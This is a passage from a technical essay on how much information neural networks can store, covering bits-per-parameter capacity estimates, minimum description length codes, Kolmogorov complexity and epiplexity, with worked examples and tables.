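| Adapter on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

The whole-model figure is close to the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found at 32-bit precision. The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and three of almost equal size differed by half depending on which matrices they modified. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, the feed-forward adapter stored more than four times as much per parameter as the attention adapter. The attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate, so better settings might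 narrow the difference.

The amount an adapter can store also depends on the scale of the frozen model's output. On a frozen model with random weights, the rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter after 64,000 steps, compared with 2.80 on a model pretrained on Wikipedia articles. Tan and colleagues traced the difference to the random model's scores, which were so small that the model could never give any token a probability above about 2%. This limited the saving to half of each token's 11 bits. When they added a single trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter's capacity on the random model rose more than fourfold, to 3.23 bits per parameter. That was more than the 2.96 it stored on the Wikipedia model with the same addition, so the adapter did not need pretrained features to store data.

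### Why there is no universal constant

Other architectures and tasks give other values. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.0 bit per parameter for an image classifier and 1.7 for a time-series model, both trained to convergence on its synthetic data in a 16-bit format. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports 0.785 for its small transformers. Part of the variation comes from how people count parameters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers to memorise random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with a separate token for every entity. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts and 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest transformer that learned them all had 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. Dividing by those parameters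 alone gives 152 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold, so the table must hold most of the information. Dividing by all the parameters gives about 2.2.

Training also affects the figure. Every entry in the adapter table was still rising when training stopped, by 2 to 7% with each doubling of the training steps. Basareh and colleagues trained on each fact up to 40,000 times and searched widely for good training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the table had to grow roughly as the 1.5 power of the number of facts. With the full search, it grew much more slowly than the number of facts.

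A model can lose bits it has already stored. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models on invented biographies using ternary weights, which take only three values and so can hold at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits each. Under the usual schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate, models with 25 million parameters reached 0.35 to 0.40 bits per parameter, then lost most of that information before training ended. They finished with 9% of what an identically trained 16-bit model stored. Keeping the learning rate high until the last tenth of training raised the final figure 2.7 times, so the ternary weights alone did not cause the low result.

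All the measured values are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, because gradient training may fail to find the settings that store the most, and the predictions may not reveal everything in the weights. Much denser storage is possible in theory. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorise N facts with roughly √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. A million random yes-or-no labels would then need only about a thousand parameters, but each would have to carry about a thousand bits. The proof reduces the number of parameters by making each one extremely precise, as does the construction by Bartlett and colleagues that packs labels into the digits of a weight. The only firm upper bound on what the weights can store is the number of bits of physical memory they occupy.

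The first premise of the container argument therefore holds when limited to a particular architecture and training procedure. For transformers trained from scratch for a long time, a reasonable working range for capacity is 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 gigabits, or 3.6 gigabytes. A typical training corpus for such a model has 15 trillion tokens. The tokenizer in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) averages 3.94 characters per token of English, and at that rate the corpus would be about 59 trillion characters.

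Estimating the information in the corpus requires a code length per token. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measured how well 56 open models compress a mixture of books, web pages, computer code and research papers. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from the company Meta, needed 2.822 bits per token, while the uncompressed text took 32.84. At that rate,

15 trillion tokens × 2.822 bits = 42.3 terabits

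which is almost 1,500 times what the model can store.

The estimate is rough. The test mixture differs from the training corpus, and Yuan and colleagues scored passages of 1,024 tokens separately, so the figure does not account for documents repeated many times in a corpus. A better model would also compress the text further. The capacity is uncertain too, since Morris and colleagues trained no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters. These uncertainties probably do not close a gap of three orders of magnitude. Even if an 8-billion-parameter model could use all 16 bits of every parameter, it would hold 128 gigabits, and the corpus would still be 330 times too large.

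A language model trained on such a corpus for a single pass is therefore not overparameterised in the sense of having room to store its training data. Its capacity is one bit for every 520 tokens. If all of it went to storing passages word for word, the model could hold about 10 billion tokens, or 0.07% of the corpus. It could reproduce many individual texts but could not interpolate the whole corpus.

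This model therefore has no surplus capacity under the total version of the container claim. The regularity version is harder to apply because nobody knows how many bits of regularity the corpus contains. The amount may be modest for facts alone. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together have about 20 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold that much at 2 bits per parameter.

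Image classifiers are in the opposite position, mainly because a classifier receives the image as input and has to encode only the label, while a language model has to encode every token of its training text. A label with ten possible values contains at most 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 contain at most 166,000 bits, about as much as 59,000 tokens of text. The following table compares four training runs, using a capacity of 1 bit per parameter for the classifiers (as in *Local Redundancy*), 2 for the adapter and 3.6 for the language model.

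| Training run | Bits to be predicted | Estimated capacity in bits | Capacity ÷ data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 labels, small Inception (1.65 million parameters) | 166,000 | 1.65 million | 10 |
| ImageNet labels, classifier with 25 million parameters | 12.8 million | 25 million | 2 |
| 10,000 answers of 200 tokens, rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model | 5.6 million | 80 million | 14 |
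| 15 trillion tokens, language model with 8 billion parameters | 42.3 trillion | 28.8 billion | 0.0007 |

The classifier rows agree with the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which networks of about these sizes fitted all or nearly all of the labels. The adapter has about 40 million parameters, for which Tan and colleagues estimate a capacity of 80 million bits. The fine-tuning dataset is hypothetical and assumes the same 2.822 bits per token, but many real ones are of similar size or smaller. Fine-tuning all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model on it would give a ratio of about 5,000. Most fine-tuning runs are therefore overparameterised, even when the same model's pretraining was not.

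Surplus capacity in a fine-tuning run can go almost entirely unused. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter for three passes on 2,000 three-digit additions. Its 2.2 million parameters could store over 4 million bits, at 2 bits each. Accuracy on new additions rose from 77% to about 95%. To measure how much the adapter had stored about its particular examples, they compared how much it shortened the code for the training answers and for unseen ones. They then corrected the difference using adapters trained on other additions. The result was about 193 bits for the whole training set.

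The adapter could store arbitrary content when the training data contained it. On another task, Tan and colleagues planted questions whose answers were random two-digit codes, and the same kind of adapter stored 92% of the bits in those codes. When they instead trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers it generates itself, it stored none of the bits, because the model almost never guessed a code correctly and so was almost never rewarded.

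## Description length: counting the model's bits together with the data's

The adapter that Tan and colleagues trained on additions had room for over 4 million bits and stored about 193, an amount nobody could have predicted from its capacity. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, adds the bits needed to describe the model that training produced to the bits needed to describe the data once the model is known. More detail in the model reduces this total as long as it saves more bits in describing the data than it adds to the model's description. Overfitting begins when the extra detail takes more bits to describe than it saves.

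### A message in two parts

The simplest version is the two-part code, as explained by Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. A sender has the labels of a dataset, and a receiver has only the inputs. The sender first transmits a hypothesis H, such as a particular polynomial, and then whatever the receiver still needs to recover the labels D exactly:

description length = L(H) + L(D | H)

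The second term is the cross-entropy loss of H on the labels, in bits. A straight line takes fewer bits to send than a high-degree polynomial but leaves larger errors to correct. Sender and receiver must agree on the code for hypotheses before the data arrive. Otherwise the sender could give the best-fitting polynomial a one-bit name, and a perfect fit would always have the shortest total description.

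To find the cost of a parameter, suppose it lies between 0 and 1 and the sender rounds it to a grid with spacing δ. Naming a grid point takes log₂(1/δ) bits. Rounding also worsens the fit a little, which lengthens the second part of the message in proportion to nδ², where n is the number of observations. The total,

log₂(1/δ) + c × nδ²

is smallest when δ is a constant divided by √n. Apart from a constant, each parameter therefore costs log₂ √n, or ½ log₂ n bits. This spacing roughly matches the sampling error of the parameter, so further digits would only record noise.

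### What six more coefficients must save

Suppose we have 100 observations and consider replacing a polynomial of degree 3 with one of degree 9. The six extra coefficients cost ½ log₂ 100 ≈ 3.3 bits each, or about 20 bits in total. If the noise is Gaussian and the sender estimates its variance from the residuals, the data part of the message takes (n/2) log₂ RSS bits plus a constant, where RSS is the residual sum of squares. Degree 9 gives the shorter message only if

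50 × log₂(RSS₃ / RSS₉) > 19.9

which means that RSS must fall by more than 24%. If the true curve is a cubic, the extra coefficients fit only noise. RSS then falls by about 6% on average, which saves less than 5 bits. MDL keeps the cubic, because 20 bits of coefficients would save only 5 bits of data.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) also selects the model that minimises the code length of the data plus (k/2) log₂ n, where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. Gideon Schwarz derived it in 1978 from Bayesian model comparison. Akaike's information criterion (AIC), from 1973, instead adds log₂ e ≈ 1.44 bits per parameter regardless of n, because it estimates how well the fitted model will encode new data. On average, a coefficient that fits only noise shortens the code for the training data by 0.72 bits and lengthens the code for new data by the same amount,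 so the training code length understates the code length for new data by 1.44 bits per coefficient.

The table shows how far RSS must fall to justify the six coefficients under each criterion.

| Observations | Average fall from fitting noise | Fall required by AIC | Fall required by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 11% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

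AIC's threshold stays at about twice the average effect of noise, so noise alone sometimes exceeds it. AIC keeps a single useless coefficient about 16% of the time, even in very large samples. BIC keeps one 3% of the time at 100 observations, and this rate approaches zero as the sample grows, but BIC also discards small real effects more often.

### Where counting parameters fails

The formula of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter applies only when there are far fewer parameters than observations. On Lukoševičius's ten points, the degree-nine polynomial leaves no residual, so the formula gives the data a code length of minus infinity and selects the worst curve. The error comes from the constant that the formula leaves out. If the observed values have three decimals, there are about 2,500 possible values between −1.2 and 1.3, and ten of them take about 113 bits. Coefficients that can reproduce any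 ten such values must also take about 113 bits, but the formula counts only 17.

Models with the same number of parameters can also differ in flexibility. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt with two formulas from psychophysics, Fechner's and Stevens's, that relate, for example, the intensity of a light to its perceived brightness. Both have two free parameters. The experimenters generated many small samples from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each. Stevens's formula fitted better in 67% of the trials.

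Rissanen's later version of MDL replaces the parameter count with the model's parametric complexity. For yes-or-no labels on N fixed inputs, this is log₂ of a sum over all 2^N possible labelings, where each labeling contributes the highest probability that any setting of the parameters gives it. If the model can give every labeling probability 1 under some setting, the sum is 2^N and the complexity is N bits, however many parameters the model has.

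This avoids counting an absurd number of bits for a network with millions of weights, but sending the labels without any model also takes N bits. The code would therefore save no bits on any labels, true or random. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels come close to this case. A code that explains why networks with this much capacity predict well has to depend on what they learn from the data.

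### Noisy weights

Hinton and van Camp reduced the number of bits needed to describe a network by making its weights imprecise. Training sets the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution Q for each weight, instead of a single value. The sender and receiver share a second distribution P, which defines the code for the weights.

The sender uses random bits to draw a precise value for each weight from Q, then encodes it with P. This takes many bits, but once the receiver has decoded all the labels, he can repeat the training, reconstruct Q and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits count as an extra message, so their number is subtracted from the total length. The net number of bits for a weight is the average of log₂(Q(w)/P(w)), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*,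 trace this "bits-back" argument to work by Wallace in 1990.

For example, suppose P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight with mean 0 takes 2.6 bits to encode if its own standard deviation is 0.1, 0.46 bits if it is 0.5, and no bits if it is 1. Imprecise weights make the outputs noisier, so the errors take more bits to encode, and training balances the bits for the weights against the bits for the errors. Ordinary weight decay is a cruder version that penalizes the size of a weight but ignores its precision.

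Hinton and van Camp tested the method by predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements each. Their network had 521 weights and only 105 training cases. They divided its squared error on 420 test cases by the error from always guessing the mean. Without a penalty the result was 0.967, hardly better than guessing the mean. Carefully tuned weight decay reduced it to 0.317. With noisy weights it was 0.286 in the run with the shortest total description length out of five.

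However, the network with the shortest description was useless. Every weight except the output bias had the same negative value, and the relative error was about 1.0. Hinton and van Camp called this a "serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of coding weights. They avoided this solution by counting only 5% of the weights' bits at first and raising the share to 100% during training. Their good result was therefore a local minimum of the description length, so it supports limiting the information in weights but not always choosing the shortest description.

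### Sending a network without sending its weights

The prequential code avoids choosing a code for the weights. Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied it to image classifiers in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. It works as follows for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

1. Sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. Both have the images.
2. The sender transmits the first ten labels without a model, at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits each.
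3. Both train the network on these ten examples. Because they use the same seed, they get identical networks.
4. The sender encodes the next ten labels with the probabilities that this network gives them, and the receiver decodes them.
5. Both retrain on all twenty examples, and the sender encodes the next twenty labels with the new network. The process repeats, doubling the number of known labels each time, until the receiver has them all.

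The code length is the total number of bits sent in these steps. At the end, the receiver can train the final network without having received any of its weights.

Extra parameters therefore lengthen the code only if they make the network predict the next labels worse. In classical models they do, and the prequential code then adds the same number of bits for the parameters as the two-part code. With k parameters and i examples, the variance of the fit adds about k/(2i) × log₂ e bits to the code for the next label. Adding this up from the first example to the nth gives roughly (k/2) log₂ n bits. A large network that predicts as well as a small one from the same number of examples needs no extra bits for its additional parameters.

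Blier and Ollivier compared several codes on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Code lengths are in thousands of bits and include the bits for the model.

| Code for the training labels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, compressed network (weights only) | over 400 | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational (noisy weights) | 24.1 | 89.0 | 61.6% |
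| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential, switching between models | 4.05 | 34.6 | 93.3% |

A two-part code, which sends the weights directly, fails to compress the labels even after the weights are pruned and rounded. At 32 bits per weight, a network with a million weights would take about 200 times as many bits as the CIFAR-10 labels themselves. The variational code, a descendant of Hinton and van Camp's method, does compress the labels, but it favours small networks that predict poorly. With the prequential code, a network with 13 convolutional layers encoded the labels in about 0.9 bits each, compared with 3.3 without a model. This network therefore compresses the labels, although the two-part code makes it look far too complex for its data.

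The variational code's poor performance has no settled explanation. Blier and Ollivier suspect that independent Gaussian weights approximate the ideal distribution poorly, or that training does not find the best settings. They also raise the possibility that the ideal Bayesian code might itself be long. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that asymptotically optimal variational codes exist for Transformer encoders, which suggests that the weakness is not inherent in variational codes.

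The prequential code also shows overfitting when data are scarce. The large network encoded early CIFAR-10 labels at more than 3.3 bits each, worse than using no model, and needed about 5,000 labels to make up for the extra bits. The code in the last row of the table avoids this by using whichever model encodes each block best. Switching between longer and shorter training of the same network worked almost as well, at 34.9 thousand bits, so the extra bits early on came largely from training too long on few examples.

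No code can shorten random labels appreciably, because there are far fewer short messages than possible sets of labels. The chance of saving more than about ten bits is below one in a thousand. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network with the variational method on random MNIST labels, the code length approached that of using no model, and the weights held almost no information. On the true labels, the same method compressed well, and about half of the description was in the weights. Description length therefore distinguishes Zhang and colleagues' two runs, unlike the VC dimension.

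### Regret and the generalisation gap

The prequential code describes the labels and the final network together. The network's share is the code's total length minus the bits that the labels would take if the receiver already had the final network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) depicts this share as the area under the learning curve and above its final level. The same area also gives an estimate of epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

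The result depends on which final loss one subtracts from the prequential code length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the final network's loss on the training labels and calls the difference the prequential regret. In the example of 1,000 yes-or-no labels with one in ten flipped, encoding each label before training on it takes at least 0.469 bits on average, so the prequential code takes at least 469 bits. A final network that interpolates encodes the same labels in almost no bits, so its regret includes the 469 bits of noise as well as the bits used to learn the rule. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the loss on test data instead. That loss already contains the unavoidable noise, so most of the noise cancels.

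Yang and colleagues prove that, near interpolation, the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained weights. This length is the number of bits needed to identify the weights among those the same procedure could have produced from the same inputs with other labels. The result holds partly because the labels determine the weights, given the inputs and the seed, so describing the weights cannot take more bits than describing the labels. The theorem strengthens this bound by subtracting the final training loss.

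The theorem requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could by working backwards from its weights. Yang and colleagues note that underfitting and strong memorisation both violate this condition, and that nobody can check it directly for a real network. It may be hard to meet, since changing a single label will usually change at least the last digits of some weights. Someone working backwards could then identify the labels with certainty, and only a network with zero training loss would meet the condition. The prequential code also uses all its bits for labels and none explicitly for weights. A newer method, requential coding, produces a code for the trained model itself.

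Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying depth, batch size, weight decay, dropout and seed. The regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether measured in loss or in classification error. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. The results were similar for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, apart from three badly underfitted ones with negative regret.

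The high correlation is less surprising given that the regret is itself a kind of generalisation gap. Over the course of training, it adds up the network's losses on examples it has not yet trained on and subtracts its loss on examples it has. The correlation is also with the generalisation gap, not with test error. The guarantee on test error that Yang and colleagues derive from their theorem is vacuous as stated, because it includes a term for specifying which examples were in the training set. This term alone is so large that the bound would hold even if every test answer were wrong.

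### When the shortest program must fit the noise

A two-part code can leave noise out of the model and send it as corrections. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, asked what happens without this freedom, when the learner must choose the shortest computer program that fits every training label, wrong ones included. If a fixed rule determines the labels and chance flips each one with probability p, the program's error on new labels approaches

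2p(1 − p)

as the training set grows. With one label in ten flipped, the limit is 18%, although the rule alone would be wrong only 10% of the time. For other kinds of noise, they prove that the limit is at most about 28% when some program achieves 10%. The shortest program therefore does worse than the best predictor but still much better than guessing.

One program that fits all the data contains the rule and a list of exceptions. New inputs would almost never match the list, so the program's error on them would stay near 10%. But the list has to identify each exceptional input. If 20 bits are enough to tell 1,000 inputs apart, listing 100 exceptions takes about 2,000 bits.

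The program can store the same flips in fewer bits by using a function that answers "flip" on a random tenth of all inputs. The chance that one such function flips exactly the right training labels is about 2^−469. A list of somewhat more than 2^469 such functions will therefore probably contain a match, and its position in the list takes only about 469 bits to write down. But the matching function also flips a tenth of all new inputs. The program is then wrong on 18% of new inputs, 9% where noise flips the label and the function does not, and 9% where the function flips it and noise does not. Manoj and Srebro prove that the shortest program must behave this way, because after storing the noise it has almost no bits left to record which inputs were in the training set.

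Noise can thus harm predictions more when the model stores it efficiently. With a rule of 20 bits, the interpolating program takes 489 bits plus a small overhead, about the same as a two-part message containing the rule and the corrections. But the corrections apply only to the training examples, while noise inside the program affects every prediction. Grünwald describes a variant of MDL, due to Andrei Kolmogorov, that settles such near-ties by choosing the shortest hypothesis, here the 20-bit rule.

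Trading fit against length also solves the problem. Manoj and Srebro compare the interpolating program with structural risk minimisation, which minimises a suitable combination of training error and program length. For any program h with true error L(h) and a length of |h| bits, its expected error after m examples is at most

L(h) + constant × [ |h|/m + √(L(h) × |h|/m) ]

For the 20-bit rule, both terms in the brackets shrink towards zero as m grows, so the error approaches 10%. The learner can leave the flipped labels unfitted, because fitting them would take far more bits than the reduction in training error justifies. But the result depends on how the method weighs bits against training error. Grünwald and Langford found classification problems in which a version of MDL that makes no assumptions about the noise keeps choosing overly complex models, however much data it has.

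Neither result carries over directly to trained networks. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, and the program that stores noise in so few bits would take impossibly long to run. Manoj and Srebro leave open whether the smallest network that fits all its training labels would behave the same way.

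## The information in a dataset: structure and noise

In the example with 1,000 labels, one in ten of them flipped, the shortest program that reproduces every label takes about 489 bits, but only the 20 bits of the rule help predict new labels. Whether a model's capacity exceeds the information in its data therefore depends on whether we count all 489 bits or only those 20.

### Several sizes for one dataset

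Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and a rule that takes 20 bits to write down labels half of the inputs yes and half no. Random noise then flips 20% of the labels. The table shows how many bits of information the dataset contains under different definitions.

| Definition | Clean labels | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 1,010,000 | 1,010,000 |
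| Entropy of inputs and labels together | 1,000,000 | 1,007,219 |
| Entropy of the labels alone, H(Y) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Entropy of the labels given the inputs, H(Y\|X) | 0 | 7,219 |
| Kolmogorov complexity of the labels given the inputs | about 20 | about 7,250 |
| Structure that a learner can use | about 20 | at most 20 |

The inputs account for nearly all of the first two rows, and a classifier does not have to store them. The entropy of the labels alone stays at 10,000 bits because yes and no remain equally common after the flips. H(Y|X) rises because someone who knows the rule still has 0.722 bits of uncertainty about each label.

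Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data and then stops. Unlike entropy, it needs no probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of 10,000 ones in a row, which a very short program can print. For n independent yes-or-no events of probability p, the complexity is close to n times the entropy of one event, so a list of the flips takes about 7,200 bits. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be much larger than the 20 bits in the table, so that figure assumes an agreed language. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, although any compression program gives an upper limit.

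### ImageNet's labels

Each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training labels takes at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, so together they contain at most 12.8 megabits. At the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values of 8 bits each, the images take up about 1.5 trillion bits, 120,000 times as many as the labels. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 25 million parameters could store 50 megabits, about four times what the labels need but only a tiny fraction of the image data.

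The factor of four is rough. It would be two at the 1.0 bits per parameter in *Local Redundancy*, and seven at the 3.6 of Morris and colleagues. The 12.8 megabits are also an upper limit on the information in the labels, because the images help to predict them. The safer conclusion is only that the network can store the labels, since Zhang and colleagues' Inception V3, which is about this size, fitted 95% of ImageNet's labels even when they were random.

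The limit of 12.8 megabits is the same for true and random labels. It measures the space needed to memorise the labels, not how much there is to learn.

### Why counting noise gives the wrong prediction

A model that can store 5,000 bits has 250 times the capacity it needs for the clean labels of the first example, so the total version of the container claim predicts overfitting. After the flips, the labels contain about 7,250 bits, more than the model can hold, and the same claim predicts no overfitting. This implies that noisier labels make overfitting less likely, but when Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels, test error rose steadily.

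The flips add about 7,200 bits to the data but no learnable structure, and they make the rule harder to find. A clean label provides 1 bit about the rule's answer, while a label with a one in five chance of being wrong provides only 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. A learner therefore needs about 3.6 noisy labels to get as much information as one clean label.

The total is still the right quantity for deciding whether a model can memorise every label. To predict overfitting, the account has to count structure and noise separately. If a model learns the structure before it fits any noise, as the third premise assumes, the noise it can hold is at most

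the smaller of (capacity − structure) and (noise in the labels)

For the model with 5,000 bits, this is 0 on the clean labels and 4,980 bits on the flipped ones, so it now correctly predicts more overfitting on the flipped labels. It leaves out the accidental patterns that Guerzhoy and Zhang describe, which can mislead a model even when every label is correct, and it requires a way to measure structure.

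### Splitting the shortest description

Kolmogorov proposed splitting the shortest description of a string into a model and the remaining detail. The model is a set of strings that includes the data, and the detail is the data's position in a list of the set's members. For many sets, the combined length of the two parts is as short as the data's Kolmogorov complexity. As Grünwald and Vitányi explain, the simplest of these sets contains the meaningful information.

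For the flipped labels, a suitable set contains all lists of 10,000 labels that disagree with the rule in exactly 2,000 places. Describing the set takes 20 bits for the rule and about 14 for the number 2,000. The set has about 2^7,213 members, so locating the observed list in it takes 7,213 bits, for a total of 7,247. The set of all possible label lists is simpler to describe, but locating the observed list in it takes 10,000 bits. A set that contains only the observed list requires no further bits to locate it, but describing that set takes all 7,247 bits. This method assigns 34 bits to structure and the other 7,213 to noise.

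One of the method's two serious limitations is that nobody can prove that a particular string contains much structure, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). Gregory Chaitin showed that any formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any specific string's complexity exceeds it. The structure in a string cannot exceed its complexity by more than a constant, so the same limit applies to structure.

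The other limitation is that the definition allows unlimited computing time. Experimenters usually produce random flips with a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a seed of perhaps 128 bits into a long sequence that looks random. The list of flips has a Kolmogorov complexity of only 128 bits plus the length of the generator. But if the generator is cryptographically secure, no practical learner can find the seed, so the flips are noise to any such learner. Limiting the running time of the program that prints the data does not fix this, because the generator runs quickly.

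### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues solve this problem by requiring more of the program than printing the data. It must be able to calculate the probability of any possible dataset and to generate random datasets with those probabilities, each within T steps. Among all such programs, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and X is the dataset, treated as a random quantity. This is the two-part description length with a time limit. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), a name formed from "epistemic complexity". The average number of bits still needed to encode the data with P* is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). A conditional version leaves out the bits of the inputs and counts only those of the labels.

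Although a pseudorandom generator can produce its output quickly, it cannot quickly calculate the probability of a given output, because that would require finding out whether any seed produces it, and there are more than 10³⁸ possible 128-bit seeds. Finzi and colleagues prove that when a secure generator expands a random seed of k bits into n bits, the output has an entropy of k bits but a time-bounded entropy of almost n bits for any learner limited to polynomial time. The epiplexity stays close to a small constant. The flips therefore count as noise however the experimenter produced them.

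Noise can reduce epiplexity. Suppose the rule has an exception that takes 30 bits to write down and affects 20 of the 10,000 labels. If the labels are clean, a program without the exception needs about 208 bits to correct its 20 errors, so the best program includes the exception. After 20% of the labels flip, a label takes 0.32 bits to encode if it agrees with the program's answer and 2.32 bits if it disagrees. The exception then saves 2 bits on 80% of the affected labels and loses 2 bits on the rest, for a net saving of 1.2 bits per label, or 24 bits in total. This is less than the 30 bits needed to write the exception down, so the best program now omits it, and the flips have removed 30 bits of learnable structure while adding 7,219 bits of noise.

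### Estimating epiplexity from training

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks, mostly transformers. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and applying it to a dataset of M tokens takes about 2NM. Both count towards the time limit. The researchers train networks of different sizes for different lengths of time and choose the combination with the shortest total description within the limit.

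A simpler estimate of the network's length, called the prequential estimate, is the area between the learning curve and its final level. On random data the loss never falls, so the area is zero. If the data has a simple pattern, the loss falls at once and the area is small. The area is large when the loss falls slowly over a long time.

This estimate subtracts one upper limit from another, so it is not a strict bound. It also assumes that the final loss is unaffected by memorisation. If a network had memorised the flipped labels in the example, subtracting its training loss would count 7,219 bits of noise as structure, as happens with Yang and colleagues' regret measure. Finzi and colleagues mostly avoid this by training on each data point only once and using the loss on unseen data.

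*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method that uses two networks, a student and a teacher. The student generates candidate training examples from its own predictions. The teacher, which trains on real data, chooses among them so that the chosen examples follow the teacher's probabilities. The code records only which candidates the teacher chose. A receiver with the same random seed can generate the same candidates and use the recorded choices to repeat the student's training.

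The number of bits per choice is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. Suppose the data are tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. If the teacher assigns heads the correct probability and the student assigns it one half, each toss takes about 0.531 bits. Once the student's probability matches the teacher's, a toss takes almost no bits, although its entropy is still 0.469 bits. Each recorded choice also has an overhead of a few bits, so in practice one choice covers a large batch of examples.

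Because the code does not have to reproduce the real data, it leaves out most of their noise. By this measure, text contains more structure than images, and random strings contain almost none. The method takes two to ten times as long as ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate is usually several times larger, but that both methods rank similar datasets in much the same order.

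### Cellular automata, chess and text

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets a cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so 8 bits specify any rule. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to take the starting state of 64 cells and predict their state 48 steps later. The results differed greatly between the three rules they compared, even though all three are the same length.

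| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Hardly falls | Close to the maximum | Close to zero |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes these datasets, because one short program can simulate any of the three rules. But for a learner with limited computation, rule 30 produces noise and rule 54 produces a mixture of noise and structure.

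The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board position and one with the position first. Both formats contain the same games and so have the same entropy. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but the reverse is hard. With enough compute, putting the position first gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, models trained on this format were better at judging which side was ahead and equally good at chess puzzles.

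To compare larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and amount of training data. In these formulas, the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D is (D₀/D)^β, where D₀ and β are constants for each kind of data. With unlimited compute, the best training length equals the size M of the dataset. The area under the curve and above its final level is then

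S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × M^(1−β)

in natural units, which one divides by 0.693 to get bits. Their constants give the following values for one trillion tokens.

| Data | β | D₀ | Structure (gigabits) | Noise (gigabits) | Share of structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.285 | 1.49 billion | 90 | 2,660 | 3.3% |
| Images of 32 × 32 tokens from a learned code | 0.560 | 163 million | 14 | 4,800 | 0.3% |
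| Video, tokens from a learned code | 0.718 | 179 million | 7.5 | 1,660 | 0.4% |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.399 | 1.95 million | 5 | 3,330 | 0.2% |

Language has a small β, so the loss keeps falling over a very long training run. A token is a piece of a word in one row and a pixel in another, so the rows do not compare equal amounts of data. But even for language, almost all of the information is noise to these models, so comparing capacity with total information would mostly mean comparing it with noise.

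### When more computation leaves less to learn

Predicting rule 54 also shows how epiplexity depends on the time limit. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues compared two kinds of transformer at predicting the automaton's state 64 steps ahead. One predicted the final state directly, while the other wrote out an intermediate state every four steps, which takes more computation but lets it simulate the automaton.

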